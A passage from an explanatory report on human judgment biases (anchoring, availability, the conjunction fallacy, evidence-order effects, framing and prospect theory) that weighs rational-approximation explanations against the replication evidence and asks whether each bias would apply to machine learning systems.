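The overall level of adjustment is harder to interpret. Even when time was free and mistakes were costly, people covered only 58% and 44% of the distance, although a walk with free steps should continue until the bias is gone. Participants may still have hurried because they wanted to finish. But even a perfect forecaster would fall short on this measure, because the computer drew each actual departure at random from the times that were still possible. The best prediction is therefore too late on days when the bus leaves early and too early on days when it leaves late, just as the ideal teacher in the previous section overrates the weakest students and underrates the strongest.

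That can't explain the differences between conditions, but they might still have a less interesting cause than unfinished adjustment. Someone who is penalized for every second but not for mistakes has no reason to look at the commuter's arrival time.

The provided anchors had only a modest effect. Predictions averaged 12.1 minutes after a high anchor and 10.0 after a low one. In the example timetable the buses ran 20 minutes apart, which would put the anchors 20 minutes apart too and make the index about 10%. The starting points that the researchers inferred from people's answers were only 3 minutes apart, at 12.7 and 9.7 minutes, so most people seem to have started from a number other than the one in the question.

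### Deadlines don't seem to matter

Studies that only hurry people have supported the theory less well. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. In the largest, people answered some of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions after seeing an anchor presented as another person's answer. A seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. The anchors had a large effect on both groups, but the effect was no larger in the group with the time limit.

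In another study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number, the anchor. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, although the rivers in the two sets had the same average length. Giving people two minutes for the whole list instead of unlimited time made no significant difference. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

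The model has some possible defences. Two of the studies replaced the usual typed answer with a visual scale or a choice between two options, and anchoring largely vanished, so they provide little evidence about what makes it stronger. In the seven-second study, people may have known so little that extra steps wouldn't have helped, as in the payment experiments. But the second defence doesn't explain the river results, because the hints told people which way to adjust, and the model's own simulations show more adjustment when people know the direction.

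The remaining defence is that each step takes so little time that a two-minute limit doesn't interrupt anything. Röseler and colleagues say they can't rule this out but find it implausible, because people can report their individual adjustments when asked. This defence would also make the theory much harder to test.

They suggest that future models should let people adjust back and forth instead of always moving away from the anchor. The random walk already does this, but its average still gets closer to the person's belief with more steps, so stopping early leaves the average estimate near the anchor.

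Some of the older evidence has weakened too. In one of Epley and Gilovich's experiments, people who were memorising an eight-letter string adjusted 72% of the way to the correct value, compared with 101% for people who weren't. The model reproduced this difference with 14 steps for the busy group and 60 for the others. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) reports three replications with 653 people, which found anchoring again but no sign that it depended on mental load, on warnings about the bias, or on how much people enjoy thinking. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records another failed attempt to reproduce the effect of warnings. The model can also fit a result in which load makes no difference, if both groups are assigned the same number of steps.

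It is well established that people anchor, but not that they do so because they stop early. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the bus task, which Röseler and colleagues consider too unlike ordinary anchoring experiments to settle the question.

### Other explanations of human anchoring

People might treat the number as a hint. In conversation, someone who asks whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles probably thinks 2,000 is a reasonable guess. Suppose your own estimate of a percentage is 30, give or take 20, and you take the 65 in the question as someone else's guess, give or take 40. Bayes' rule gives your estimate four times the weight of theirs, so the combined estimate is 37. More thinking won't remove this shift, because it is the correct response to the evidence as you understand it. This would explain why deadlines have no effect, particularly in the seven-second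 study, where the anchors were presented as other people's answers.

Staying near an anchor can even make an estimate more accurate. Without an anchor, people guessed on average that Attila was defeated in about 953. The correct year is 451, so most of the phone-number anchors were closer to the truth than the average unanchored guess.

The hint explanation works less well for numbers that are obviously random, such as the phone digits or the wheel. Lieder and his co-authors reply that people may assume an experimenter wouldn't ask about a number if the answer were obvious. That seems implausible when the number has come from a wheel in front of them, although people may apply a habit from ordinary conversation without checking whether it fits.

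Another explanation is selective accessibility, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in the 1990s. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, you look for reasons why it might be. You remember that it crosses most of a continent, which is still on your mind when you make your estimate. Under this theory, the anchor changes which facts you use, so you don't have to adjust gradually from it. Strack and Mussweiler found that an anchor had an effect only when it was related in meaning to the question. But later researchers failed to replicate a key result of the theory, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified.

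These explanations differ in what they imply for other agents. Selective accessibility is also a bias of limited reasoners, since a mind that could recall everything it knew at once would not have it, but the limit is on memory retrieval rather than adjustment. The hint explanation requires no limit and would apply to any agent that expects questions to be informative, however much time it had. The explanations are compatible, and Lieder and his co-authors expect that people both retrieve selectively and adjust too little.

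### What a system must do for the result to apply

The mathematics holds for any system that meets its assumptions, whatever people do. Lieder and his co-authors argue that these assumptions are broad, because many other methods share the crucial property that each further step of computation helps less than the last. One of their examples is gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly changes a number in whatever direction reduces the error.

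The simplest case supports them. Suppose the penalty for an estimate $x$ is $\tfrac{k}{2}(x - x^{*})^2$, where $x^{*}$ is the right answer. Gradient descent with a step size of $\eta$ then gives

$$x_{t+1} - x^{*} = (1 - \eta k)(x_t - x^{*})$$

If $\eta k$ is 0.1, each step removes 10% of the remaining error, as in the worked example. The best stopping point and the leftover bias are also the same.

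But diminishing returns alone don't keep an estimate near its starting point. A pollster who interviews people at random also learns less from each extra interview and has good reason to stop early. The resulting average will be imprecise, but it won't be biased toward a starting number, because the method doesn't have one. Gradient descent does have a starting point, but it can overshoot the answer. If $\eta k$ is 1.5, an estimate that starts 100 units too high will be 50 units too low if the process stops after one step.

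The result therefore applies to a system that starts its calculation at the anchor, closes the gap gradually without regularly overshooting, and stops while the starting point still influences the estimate. The bias grows with distance only if the system also can't add enough steps when the anchor is further away. A program that looks the answer up or works it out from a formula meets none of these conditions. People who know the answer don't need to adjust either. In one experiment that asked about the number of countries in the United Nations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were resistant to the anchor.

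The derivation doesn't require a system to start from an irrelevant number. Lieder and his co-authors leave open whether people choose their anchors well, but they suggest some reasons why people might use whatever number is at hand. Successive questions in real life are usually related, and using a number already in mind saves the effort of finding a better one. A machine that can find a better starting point with little computation should use that instead of the number on the wheel.

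More generally, we should expect the estimate to be biased toward wherever the system starts, which could be its previous answer, a default setting, or the average of past cases. If it starts from that average, stopping early has much the same effect as the shrinkage in the previous section.

When a neural network is trained by gradient descent, stopping early can leave its weights closer to their initial values, which have nothing to do with the number in a question someone asks it later. The trained network answers by passing the question through its layers, usually without further gradient descent. The derivation applies to answering only if the layers, or the model's reasoning tokens, start from the number in the question and refine it gradually, so anchoring in language models has to be established by experiment.

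## Which errors follow from judging by a few remembered or imagined cases?

Besides adjusting a starting number, people can avoid a long calculation by thinking of a few cases and judging from those, which is called sampling. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether one throw will knock down a coconut can't calculate the probability, but they can remember some earlier throws, or imagine a few new ones, and count the hits. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) argue in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people judge most probabilities this way, without the brain representing any probabilities.

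A fair sample gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimate is unreliable if the sample is small. Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 cases to have 1,000 to 1 odds of coming within 0.02 of the true probability.

Small samples may explain probability matching. Suppose one of two responses is correct on 70% of trials. Someone who always gives that response will be right 70% of the time. People instead tend to give it on about 70% of trials, which makes them right only 58% of the time. They would do this if they imagined one outcome per trial and bet on it. If they imagined three and went with the majority, they would be right 61% of the time. People move toward always giving the better response when the rewards are larger, as they would if they imagined more outcomes per trial. A program that has stored the 70% figure can pick the better response every time.

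Matching makes choices erratic, but it doesn't distort the probabilities. They become distorted when some cases come to mind more readily than their probability warrants, or when the agent converts its count into a probability by some rule other than simple division.

### Why disasters come to mind

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) uses the example of Russian roulette with a six-round revolver. Five times in six, the player gets a thrill worth 1. Otherwise the player dies, which counts as −1 billion. An agent that imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability and averages them needs 51 samples to refuse to play at least 99.99% of the time. If the chance of death were one in a million, the agent would need almost 700,000 samples to have a 50% chance of imagining death at least once.

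The agent can do better by imagining important outcomes more often than they happen, then giving them less weight in the average. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If outcome $o$ has probability $p(o)$ and utility $u(o)$, the average utility is $\bar{u}$, and the agent draws $o$ with probability $q(o)$, the variance of its estimate after $s$ draws is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_o \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}\,\big(u(o)-\bar{u}\big)^2$$

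Drawing one outcome more often shrinks its term in this sum but leaves fewer draws for the others. The sum is smallest when moving a little probability from one outcome to another no longer helps, which happens when

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\big|u(o)-\bar{u}\big|$$

So the agent should draw each outcome in proportion to its probability times the distance of its utility from the average. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu call this utility-weighted sampling. Here is an example in which the average utility is 0:

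| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 90% | +1 | 50% |
| Small loss | 9% | −1 | 5% |
| Disaster | 1% | −81 | 45% |

By the formula, the variance is about a twentieth of what it would be with ordinary sampling.

To correct for drawing the disaster so often, the agent gives it 1/81 of the weight of the other outcomes. But the weighting has no effect when there is only one draw, so an agent that draws once puts the probability of disaster at 45% on average. The average estimate falls to 21% with two draws and 3% with five, and the overestimate disappears as the number of draws grows.

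This argument has a gap, because minimising the variance is a good way to minimise the total error only when there are many draws. The squared bias then shrinks much faster than the variance, but with few draws it can dominate. In the example above, when the average utility is estimated from five draws, utility-weighted sampling has about nine times the mean squared error of ordinary sampling, but with ten draws it has less than half. In Russian roulette, one utility-weighted draw almost always gives an estimate of −1 billion, which overstates the expected loss sixfold but leads to the right decision more than 99.99% of the time. For an agent that imagines only a handful of outcomes, the case for overweighting extremes is therefore stronger for making decisions than for making estimates.

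The agent also can't know the average utility before calculating it. Lieder and colleagues suggest that it uses the average of past outcomes instead, and that the weighting happens in memory, where an experience leaves a stronger trace the further its outcome was from that average. A gambler who has lost a dollar 1,345 times and won $1,000 once might then recall the win about as often as all the losses combined.

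### Does this explain the availability heuristic?

Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "availability heuristic" to judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Utility-weighted sampling gives a reason why extreme examples should come to mind easily, but it doesn't cover cases that don't depend on utility. For example, people wrongly think that more English words begin with *k* than have *k* as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter.

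To test the theory, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 inattentive participants and two events that served as attention checks. People tended to overestimate the frequency of events more when they rated them as more extreme, with a rank correlation of 0.46. On average, they put murder at about 160 times its true frequency and suicide at about ten times, but underestimated by half how many people had moved home. One exception was serious injury or illness, which people rated as very extreme but did not overestimate.

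The extreme events in this study were mostly rare, so the correlation has other possible explanations. If people's estimates shrink toward a middling value, they will be too high for anything rare, and murders get more news coverage than house moves. An experiment by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch avoids both problems. Participants repeatedly chose between doors that gave or took points. One door gave either 40 points or nothing, and another took either 40 points or nothing, with equal probability. Afterwards, the gains and losses of 40 came to mind first more often than the zeros, and people judged them to be more frequent. The model predicted the direction of this effect but often overestimated its size.

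The result depends on the agent having to imagine outcomes one at a time and using the same lopsided memory to judge frequency. A neural network trained to output a probability directly does neither. It can learn how often murders happen without murders being easier for it to recall than house moves. A program that plans by simulating a limited number of futures is closer to the agent in the theory, but it will overestimate disasters for this reason only if its designers or its training have made it simulate them too often.

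### Turning a count into a probability

Even a fair sample needs some interpretation. Someone who remembers one throw, which knocked down the coconut, would be rash to conclude that every throw will. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater propose that people correct for this by adding $b$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures to what they have counted. This is what Bayes' rule prescribes for a common type of prior that treats success and failure alike. If the underlying probability is $p$ and the agent draws $N$ cases, its average judgment is

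$$\frac{Np + b}{N + 2b}$$

This is shrinkage toward one half. With $b = 1$, for example, one successful throw gives an estimate of two thirds. Shrinkage makes people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, a well-documented tendency that psychologists call conservatism.

The same formula can produce the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. More than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Zhu and his co-authors suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction, because they have to check two statements against each sample. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.10, its conjunction with something else has a probability of 0.08, and $b = 1$:

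| Samples for the event | Samples for the conjunction | Event judged at | Conjunction judged at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If an agent uses 10 samples to judge a single event and 4 to judge a conjunction that includes it, the conjunction looks more probable on average, because the smaller sample leaves its estimate closer to one half. In individual comparisons, the conjunction comes out higher about 52% of the time and ties about 29% of the time. Using the same number of samples for both judgments restores the right order on average, as does using ten times as many for each.

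The model also predicts no fallacy when the event has a probability of 0.90 and the conjunction 0.80. The estimates are then 0.83 for the event, from 10 samples, and 0.70 for the conjunction, from 4 samples, so shrinkage now lowers the conjunction's estimate more. The fallacy should be most common when one part is improbable and the other is very likely, since the conjunction is then almost as probable as the improbable part. John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon found rates of up to 85% in such cases, but as low as 10% when both parts were improbable, as Costello and Watts (2016) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*.

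Those low rates also limit how much the sample sizes for conjunctions and single events can differ. With $b = 1$ and four samples, even an impossible conjunction gets an estimate of 0.17, the same as the average estimate for an event of probability 0.10 judged from ten samples. People who used these sample sizes would often commit the fallacy with pairs of improbable events too.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. Resemblance can't fully explain the fallacy, because Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found it just as often in questions about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, where people had no stereotype to compare with. It was also as common when the two parts of a conjunction described different people.

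### Assumptions behind the fallacy

Having few samples is not enough to produce the conjunction fallacy. If the agent used the same samples for both questions, it could never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. In the model, people therefore draw fresh samples for each question. This assumption fits the Linda problem poorly, because people see both statements together and could easily reuse their samples, yet they commit the fallacy more often than when they estimate each probability separately. One suggestion is that people remember only a summary of their samples.

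The other crucial assumption is that people use the same prior for every question. A coherent agent would expect a conjunction to be less probable than its parts. If it started by treating all four combinations (bank teller or not, feminist or not) as equally likely, it would add half an imaginary success and one and a half imaginary failures to the conjunction. In the example with 10 and 4 samples, its estimate for the conjunction would average 0.14 instead of 0.22, below the 0.17 for the event. Zhu and colleagues think people may use the same prior for both because it is often unclear whether a question describes one event or a conjunction. For example, "knocking a coconut down" might or might not include leaving it intact.

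A system that stores probabilities for all four combinations and adds them up as needed meets neither assumption, so it won't commit the fallacy. Most neural networks don't work this way, and one that answers each question separately may have nothing in its design to stop it from rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Its answers could be incoherent even without sampling, but the sampling model gives no reason to expect its errors to follow the human pattern.

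### Noise can produce the same errors

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain these judgments without a prior. They assume that people count remembered cases correctly in principle, but misread each one with probability $d$. Suppose you have 100 memories of days, 10 of them icy, and misread one in ten. You will miss about one icy day, but you will count about nine of the other 90 as icy, which gives an estimate of 0.18. Random mistakes inflate the frequency of rare things because there are more chances to make a mistake in that direction. In general, the average estimate is

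$$(1 - 2d)\,p + d$$

This also explains why people's estimates for separate causes of death add up to more than their estimate for all of those causes together. Each estimate of a small probability is inflated, so the sum of the estimates for $n$ causes exceeds the combined estimate by $(n-1)d$, which is 0.2 for three causes and $d = 0.1$. When there are only two possibilities, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1 on average, as people's estimates do.

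The errors should also cancel in another combination. Probability theory requires that

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Costello and Watts found that people's answers came very close to this on average, even though the separate estimates were biased. They took this as evidence that people follow probability theory but with random noise. However, at least one rival theory, in which people average the probabilities of the two parts, predicts the same result.

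The original noise model couldn't explain the Linda problem. If people misread conjunctions and single events equally often, the average estimate for a conjunction can't exceed the average estimate for either of its parts, so noise alone would produce the fallacy at most half the time. Costello and Watts therefore extended the model by assuming that people misread conjunctions more often than single events.

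With that change, the two models give identical averages for single events and conjunctions, provided that

$$d = \frac{b}{N + 2b}$$

Misreading 8.3% of single events and 16.7% of conjunctions gives the same 0.17 and 0.22 as drawing 10 and 4 samples.

The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, people recall days of all kinds and may misread both the frost and the ice. In the Bayesian sampler, they imagine only frosty days. Zhu and his co-authors asked 59 students about icy and frosty weather in England, and about "normal" and "typical" weather. Under the noise model, four combinations of their answers should average zero, while the Bayesian sampler predicted positive values for the rare pair and negative values for the common pair. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted.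 The sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 students, while the noise model best fitted those of 18.

This favors the sampler, but not decisively. In a second experiment, with less closely related kinds of weather, the noise model fitted the spread of individual answers better once the researchers allowed samples of 24 or more. A noise model in which people imagine only frosty days would make the same average predictions as the sampler. Better measurements of sample size would help, and *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* describes a way to infer sample size from how much a person's answers vary.

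The difference between the two models matters more for other agents than their similar averages suggest. Drawing more cases removes the bias in the Bayesian sampler but not in the noise model. Someone who misreads one memory in ten will estimate the probability of an icy day at 0.18 on average, whether they consult 100 memories or 10,000. To reduce the bias, they would have to check each memory more than once.

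The distortion in the noise model can also enter through training data, even though computers rarely misread what they have stored. If one in ten labels is wrong at random, a network that learns those labels perfectly will estimate 0.18 for an event whose true probability is 0.10. More computing time per estimate won't help, because the error is already in the network's weights.

### When the order of the evidence matters

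So far, the agent has had all its cases available at once. A learner that receives evidence gradually has to decide what to remember between observations, and keeping every possible explanation quickly becomes impractical. For example, there are 115,975 ways to sort just ten objects into groups.

A particle filter avoids this by keeping a small set of guesses, or particles. After each observation, the learner gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it well. It then usually draws a new set from the old one according to those weights, so poor guesses tend to disappear and copies of good ones replace them. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, applied this method to several existing experiments in which people learned to sort objects into categories, and found that a filter with a single particle described people's answers well.

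A discarded guess may turn out to be right. Suppose a learner has four guesses about a plant, two that it causes an allergic reaction and two that it prevents one. If the plant causes reactions, 80% of people who eat it have one; if it prevents them, 20% do. The first person to eat it has a reaction. The learner then draws four new guesses by copying old ones, and each copy is "causes" with probability 0.8, so there is a 41% chance that all four are. If that happens, no later evidence can bring "prevents" back. With 100 guesses split evenly, the chance of losing "prevents" after the first observation is about two in ten billion. An ideal Bayesian who started at even odds would return to them after seeing one person with a reaction and one without, in either order.

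Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects*, simulated several versions of this learner on a similar task. When the learner kept all its original guesses and only changed their weights, order made no difference on average. When it drew a new set after every observation, early evidence dominated. When it also moved the surviving guesses by a short random walk, like the one in the anchoring model, recent evidence dominated. So the order effect comes from discarding and replacing guesses, not simply from having few of them.

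People show both patterns. In an experiment by Martin Dennis and Woo-kyoung Ahn, participants saw one block of cases suggesting that a plant caused a reaction and another suggesting that it prevented one, with the evidence balanced overall. On a scale from −100 (prevents) to 100 (causes), their average rating was 18 when the "causes" block came first and −6 when it came second. Darrell Collins and David Shanks used the same cases but asked for a rating after every ten. Recent evidence then dominated, with an average rating of −23 when the "causes" block came first and 58 when it came second.

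Abbott and Griffiths reproduced both results, but only by giving the learner a prior that favored causes over preventers and having it revise its guesses whenever the experimenter asked for a rating. They made these choices knowing the results, so the fit shows only that such a learner could behave like people in both experiments. Relying on recent evidence isn't always an error, because if a plant's effects change over time, the latest cases are the most informative.

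The order of the evidence need not affect a system that updates a probability for every hypothesis, but it may affect a neural network that learns from one example at a time, because later examples change the weights that earlier ones set. A language model that reasons in writing resembles a learner with one particle because it pursues one line of text at a time. But it can usually look back at the original evidence, so an early mistake doesn't have to be permanent.

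## Are framing effects and loss aversion products of limited thought or of human preferences?

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, from 1981, is the standard example of a framing effect. Participants chose between two programs for fighting an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs are identical in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

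A related finding, the fourfold pattern, concerns gambles with a single prize or penalty. People tend to prefer a small chance of a large gain to its average value in cash, but prefer the cash when the gain is likely. They do the opposite with losses, paying extra to avoid an unlikely loss and gambling to escape a likely one.

Tversky and Kahneman explained both findings with prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the last. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The version from 1992 assigns a gain or loss of $x$ the value

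$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

By this formula, saving 600 people feels about 2.6 times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 88% as much as saving 200 for certain. 600 deaths feel 1.43 times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is 95% as bad as 400 certain deaths. The formula therefore favors the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

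The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone with this value function would risk losing $10 only for an equal chance of winning about $25 or more. Loss aversion doesn't affect the calculation for the disease problem, because neither version mixes gains with losses. Framing effects and loss aversion could therefore have different causes.

The choices themselves replicate well. IPS News' *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020) reports that more than 4,000 people in 19 countries were asked the original 1979 questions on prospect theory, and answered nearly all of them as people had in the 1970s. The disease problem is flawed, because "200 will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the gamble's description covers everyone. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option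 Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that such mismatches account for part of the effect. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the work with 1,697 people and still found the effect when the descriptions were complete.

### Depending on the wording, and in which direction

A framing effect has two parts that need separate explanations. The first is that the agent's choice depends on the wording. The second is that the choice shifts toward the sure option when outcomes are described as gains and toward the gamble when they are described as losses.

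There is a good argument that the choices of any agent with limited computation will sometimes depend on how the options are worded. Recognising that two descriptions are equivalent can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, the problem used to show that inference in Bayesian networks is intractable. A formula that can't be satisfied is equivalent to the statement "false", so an agent that could quickly recognise every equivalence could also quickly decide whether any formula can be satisfied.

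The disease problem is hard for a different reason. Converting one version into the other takes a single subtraction, but people usually see only one version. To be consistent, they would have to convert every problem into a standard form before deciding, without anyone suggesting that another description exists. Each conversion would take little effort, but they would have to do it for every decision, and most of the time it would change nothing. The paired gambles described at the start of the report fit this explanation, since people stopped choosing the worse pair once the experimenters combined the gambles for them.

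So we should expect wording to have some effect on any limited agent that receives problems in varied descriptions. The argument doesn't apply to a chess program, which always receives the position in the same format. We also can't use it to predict which equivalent descriptions an agent will fail to recognise as equivalent, because an agent that has practised with both versions of a problem may convert between them with almost no computation.

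Failing to notice that two descriptions are equivalent also doesn't explain why people's choices shift in a particular direction. An agent that failed to connect "200 saved" with "400 die" could just as easily gamble with gains and play safe with losses, the opposite of what people usually do. Across many agents with unrelated quirks, the shifts would tend to cancel out. Something else must push people in the same direction, and it could be a preference or another consequence of limited thought.

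### Noisy numbers

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) proposes that people may avoid small gambles because the brain represents quantities imprecisely, not because they dislike risk. In its model, the brain represents each amount on a logarithmic scale with random noise, then corrects for the noise by shrinking its estimate toward a typical amount. This is the same shrinkage that improved the teacher's estimates of students, applied to logarithms.

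Let $\beta$ be the fraction of the distance from the typical amount that remains after shrinkage. On average, an agent comparing a probability $p$ of winning $X$ with a certain $C$ will then prefer the gamble only if

$$p\left(\frac{X}{C}\right)^{\beta} > 1$$

If the representation were exact, $\beta$ would be 1 and the agent would choose the larger expected payoff. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent needs a 50% chance of about $24, instead of $20, to give up a certain $10. Shrinkage makes the two amounts look closer together than they are, which makes the gamble less attractive because its prize is the larger amount.

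The same calculation reproduces the usual human choices in the disease problem. With $\beta = 0.8$, saving 600 people seems 2.4 times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 80% of the certain option, and the agent chooses certainty. When the options are worded as deaths, 600 deaths seem 1.38 times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is 92% as bad as 400 certain deaths, and the agent gambles. $\beta$ has the same role in the formula as the exponent 0.88 in prospect theory, but it measures imprecision instead of taste. The result depends on the agent using the numbers as worded. If it first converted deaths into survivors, it would compare 200 with 600 in both versions and make the same choice.

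Noise in probabilities can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose an agent shrinks every probability a fifth of the way toward one half:

| Gamble | True average | Average after shrinkage | Resulting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of gaining $25 | +$2.50 | +$4.50 | Gamble |
| 90% chance of gaining $25 | +$22.50 | +$20.50 | Cash |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$4.50 | Pay to avoid it |
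| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.50 | Gamble |

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) develop a fuller account of this kind in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*. They asked people how much they would pay for various lotteries and attributed every difference between those amounts and the lotteries' average payoffs to noise, rather than to a taste for or against risk.

A stronger test is to change the noise and see whether choices change too. Efficient coding gives a way to do this. Polania (2019) describes it as the idea that brains receive more information than they can process and evolved to use their capacity where it helps behaviour most. If so, people should perceive common amounts more precisely than rare ones.

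In an experiment reported in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2020), Frydman and Jin varied which payoffs appeared most often. People's choices responded more strongly to changes in the payoffs they saw often, and they took more risks when large payoffs became more frequent. They were also faster and more accurate at judging which of two numbers was larger when those numbers were common. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin found that people's valuations were likewise more sensitive to probabilities they had come to expect. A fixed taste for risk wouldn't change with the payoffs or probabilities someone had recently seen.

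These experiments are good evidence that imprecision contributes to human risk attitudes. They also show that its effect depends on experience, so another agent that represents numbers imprecisely need not have the same attitudes as people. To match them, it would have to compress large amounts as people do, which makes sense if it has mostly encountered small ones. The calculation also doesn't give losses more weight than gains, because shrinkage reduces both alike. Some noisy coding models do produce loss aversion, but only with additional assumptions.

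### Anchoring on the certain option

Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, derive the fourfold pattern from anchoring instead. In their model, the certain amount is the anchor because it needs no calculation. The agent believes that the anchor may be exactly right, but that if it isn't, the value could be far away. It mostly dismisses a small difference between an outcome and the anchor as noise, but accepts nearly all of a large one.

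Suppose an agent chooses between a certain $2 and a 10% chance of $20. It puts a 20% probability on its anchor of $2 being exactly right, and otherwise expects a spread of about $10 around it, with noise of $1 in each outcome it considers. It then moves its estimate 99% of the way from $2 to $20, but only 74% of the way from $2 to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, the gamble seems worth $2.46. If the gamble is instead a 90% chance of $2.22, the agent moves only 29% of the way from $2 to $2.22, and the gamble seems worth $1.91. If the amounts are losses, the first gamble seems worse than a certain $2 loss and the second seems better.

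Fumarola and colleagues proved that this depends on the shape of the agent's prior. With an ordinary bell curve around the anchor, the agent shrinks all differences by the same fraction, so the rises and falls still cancel and it values the gamble correctly. The prior needs a sharp peak and thick tails to produce the human pattern, and limited computation alone doesn't give an agent such a prior.

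The model can explain an experiment by Michael Kirchler and colleagues, in which time pressure made people more cautious with gains and more willing to gamble with losses. In simulations, considering more outcomes reduces the bias, though how quickly depends on where the agent moves its anchor after each one. The experimental result fits poorly with the studies in which deadlines had no effect on ordinary anchoring. The basic model also treats gains and losses symmetrically, so it does not explain loss aversion.

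### When an extra option changes the choice

Limited precision can also make an apparently irrelevant option affect a choice. Suppose people can't decide between a cheap, slow laptop (A) and an expensive, fast one (B). Adding a third laptop (D) that is slightly slower and slightly more expensive than A tends to make them choose A, even though nobody wants D. This looks irrational, since A and B haven't changed.

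Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that letting a third option, D, affect a choice between A and B can be best for someone who can only estimate values roughly. Simple comparisons give that person extra information, such as that A beats D on both price and speed. Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent draws from the same distribution, and you know only that A is better than D. Three rankings are then equally likely, and A is better than B in two of them. Choosing A is therefore right two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time without D.

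This derivation predicts the direction of the shift without assuming that the agent has feelings about gains or losses. The effect would disappear if the agent could calculate the values of A and B exactly, since it would then learn nothing from D. It would also disappear if the agent knew a shop had added D just to make A look good, since it would then ignore the comparison. The argument is more general than the accounts of the disease problem, but it is about adding options and doesn't explain why people respond differently when the same options are described differently.

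### Prospect theory without risk

If people's risk attitudes come from difficulty in valuing gambles, similar errors should appear in problems that are equally hard but involve no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, using sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box chosen at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50. Valuing this mirror at anything else is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

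The 184 participants in the main experiment valued both versions of 12 such sets. They overvalued mirrors with a few $25 boxes and undervalued those with many, and the pattern reversed when the boxes contained losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though people who made seemingly loss-averse choices couldn't have lost money on the relevant mirrors. People who showed these patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Making the arithmetic easier changed little, so Oprea suggests that people wanted to avoid the effort of working out how to approach the problem.

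Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disagreed in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*. They found that 75% of the participants had made at least one mistake on questions testing whether they understood the payments. Among the rest, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, but valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25.

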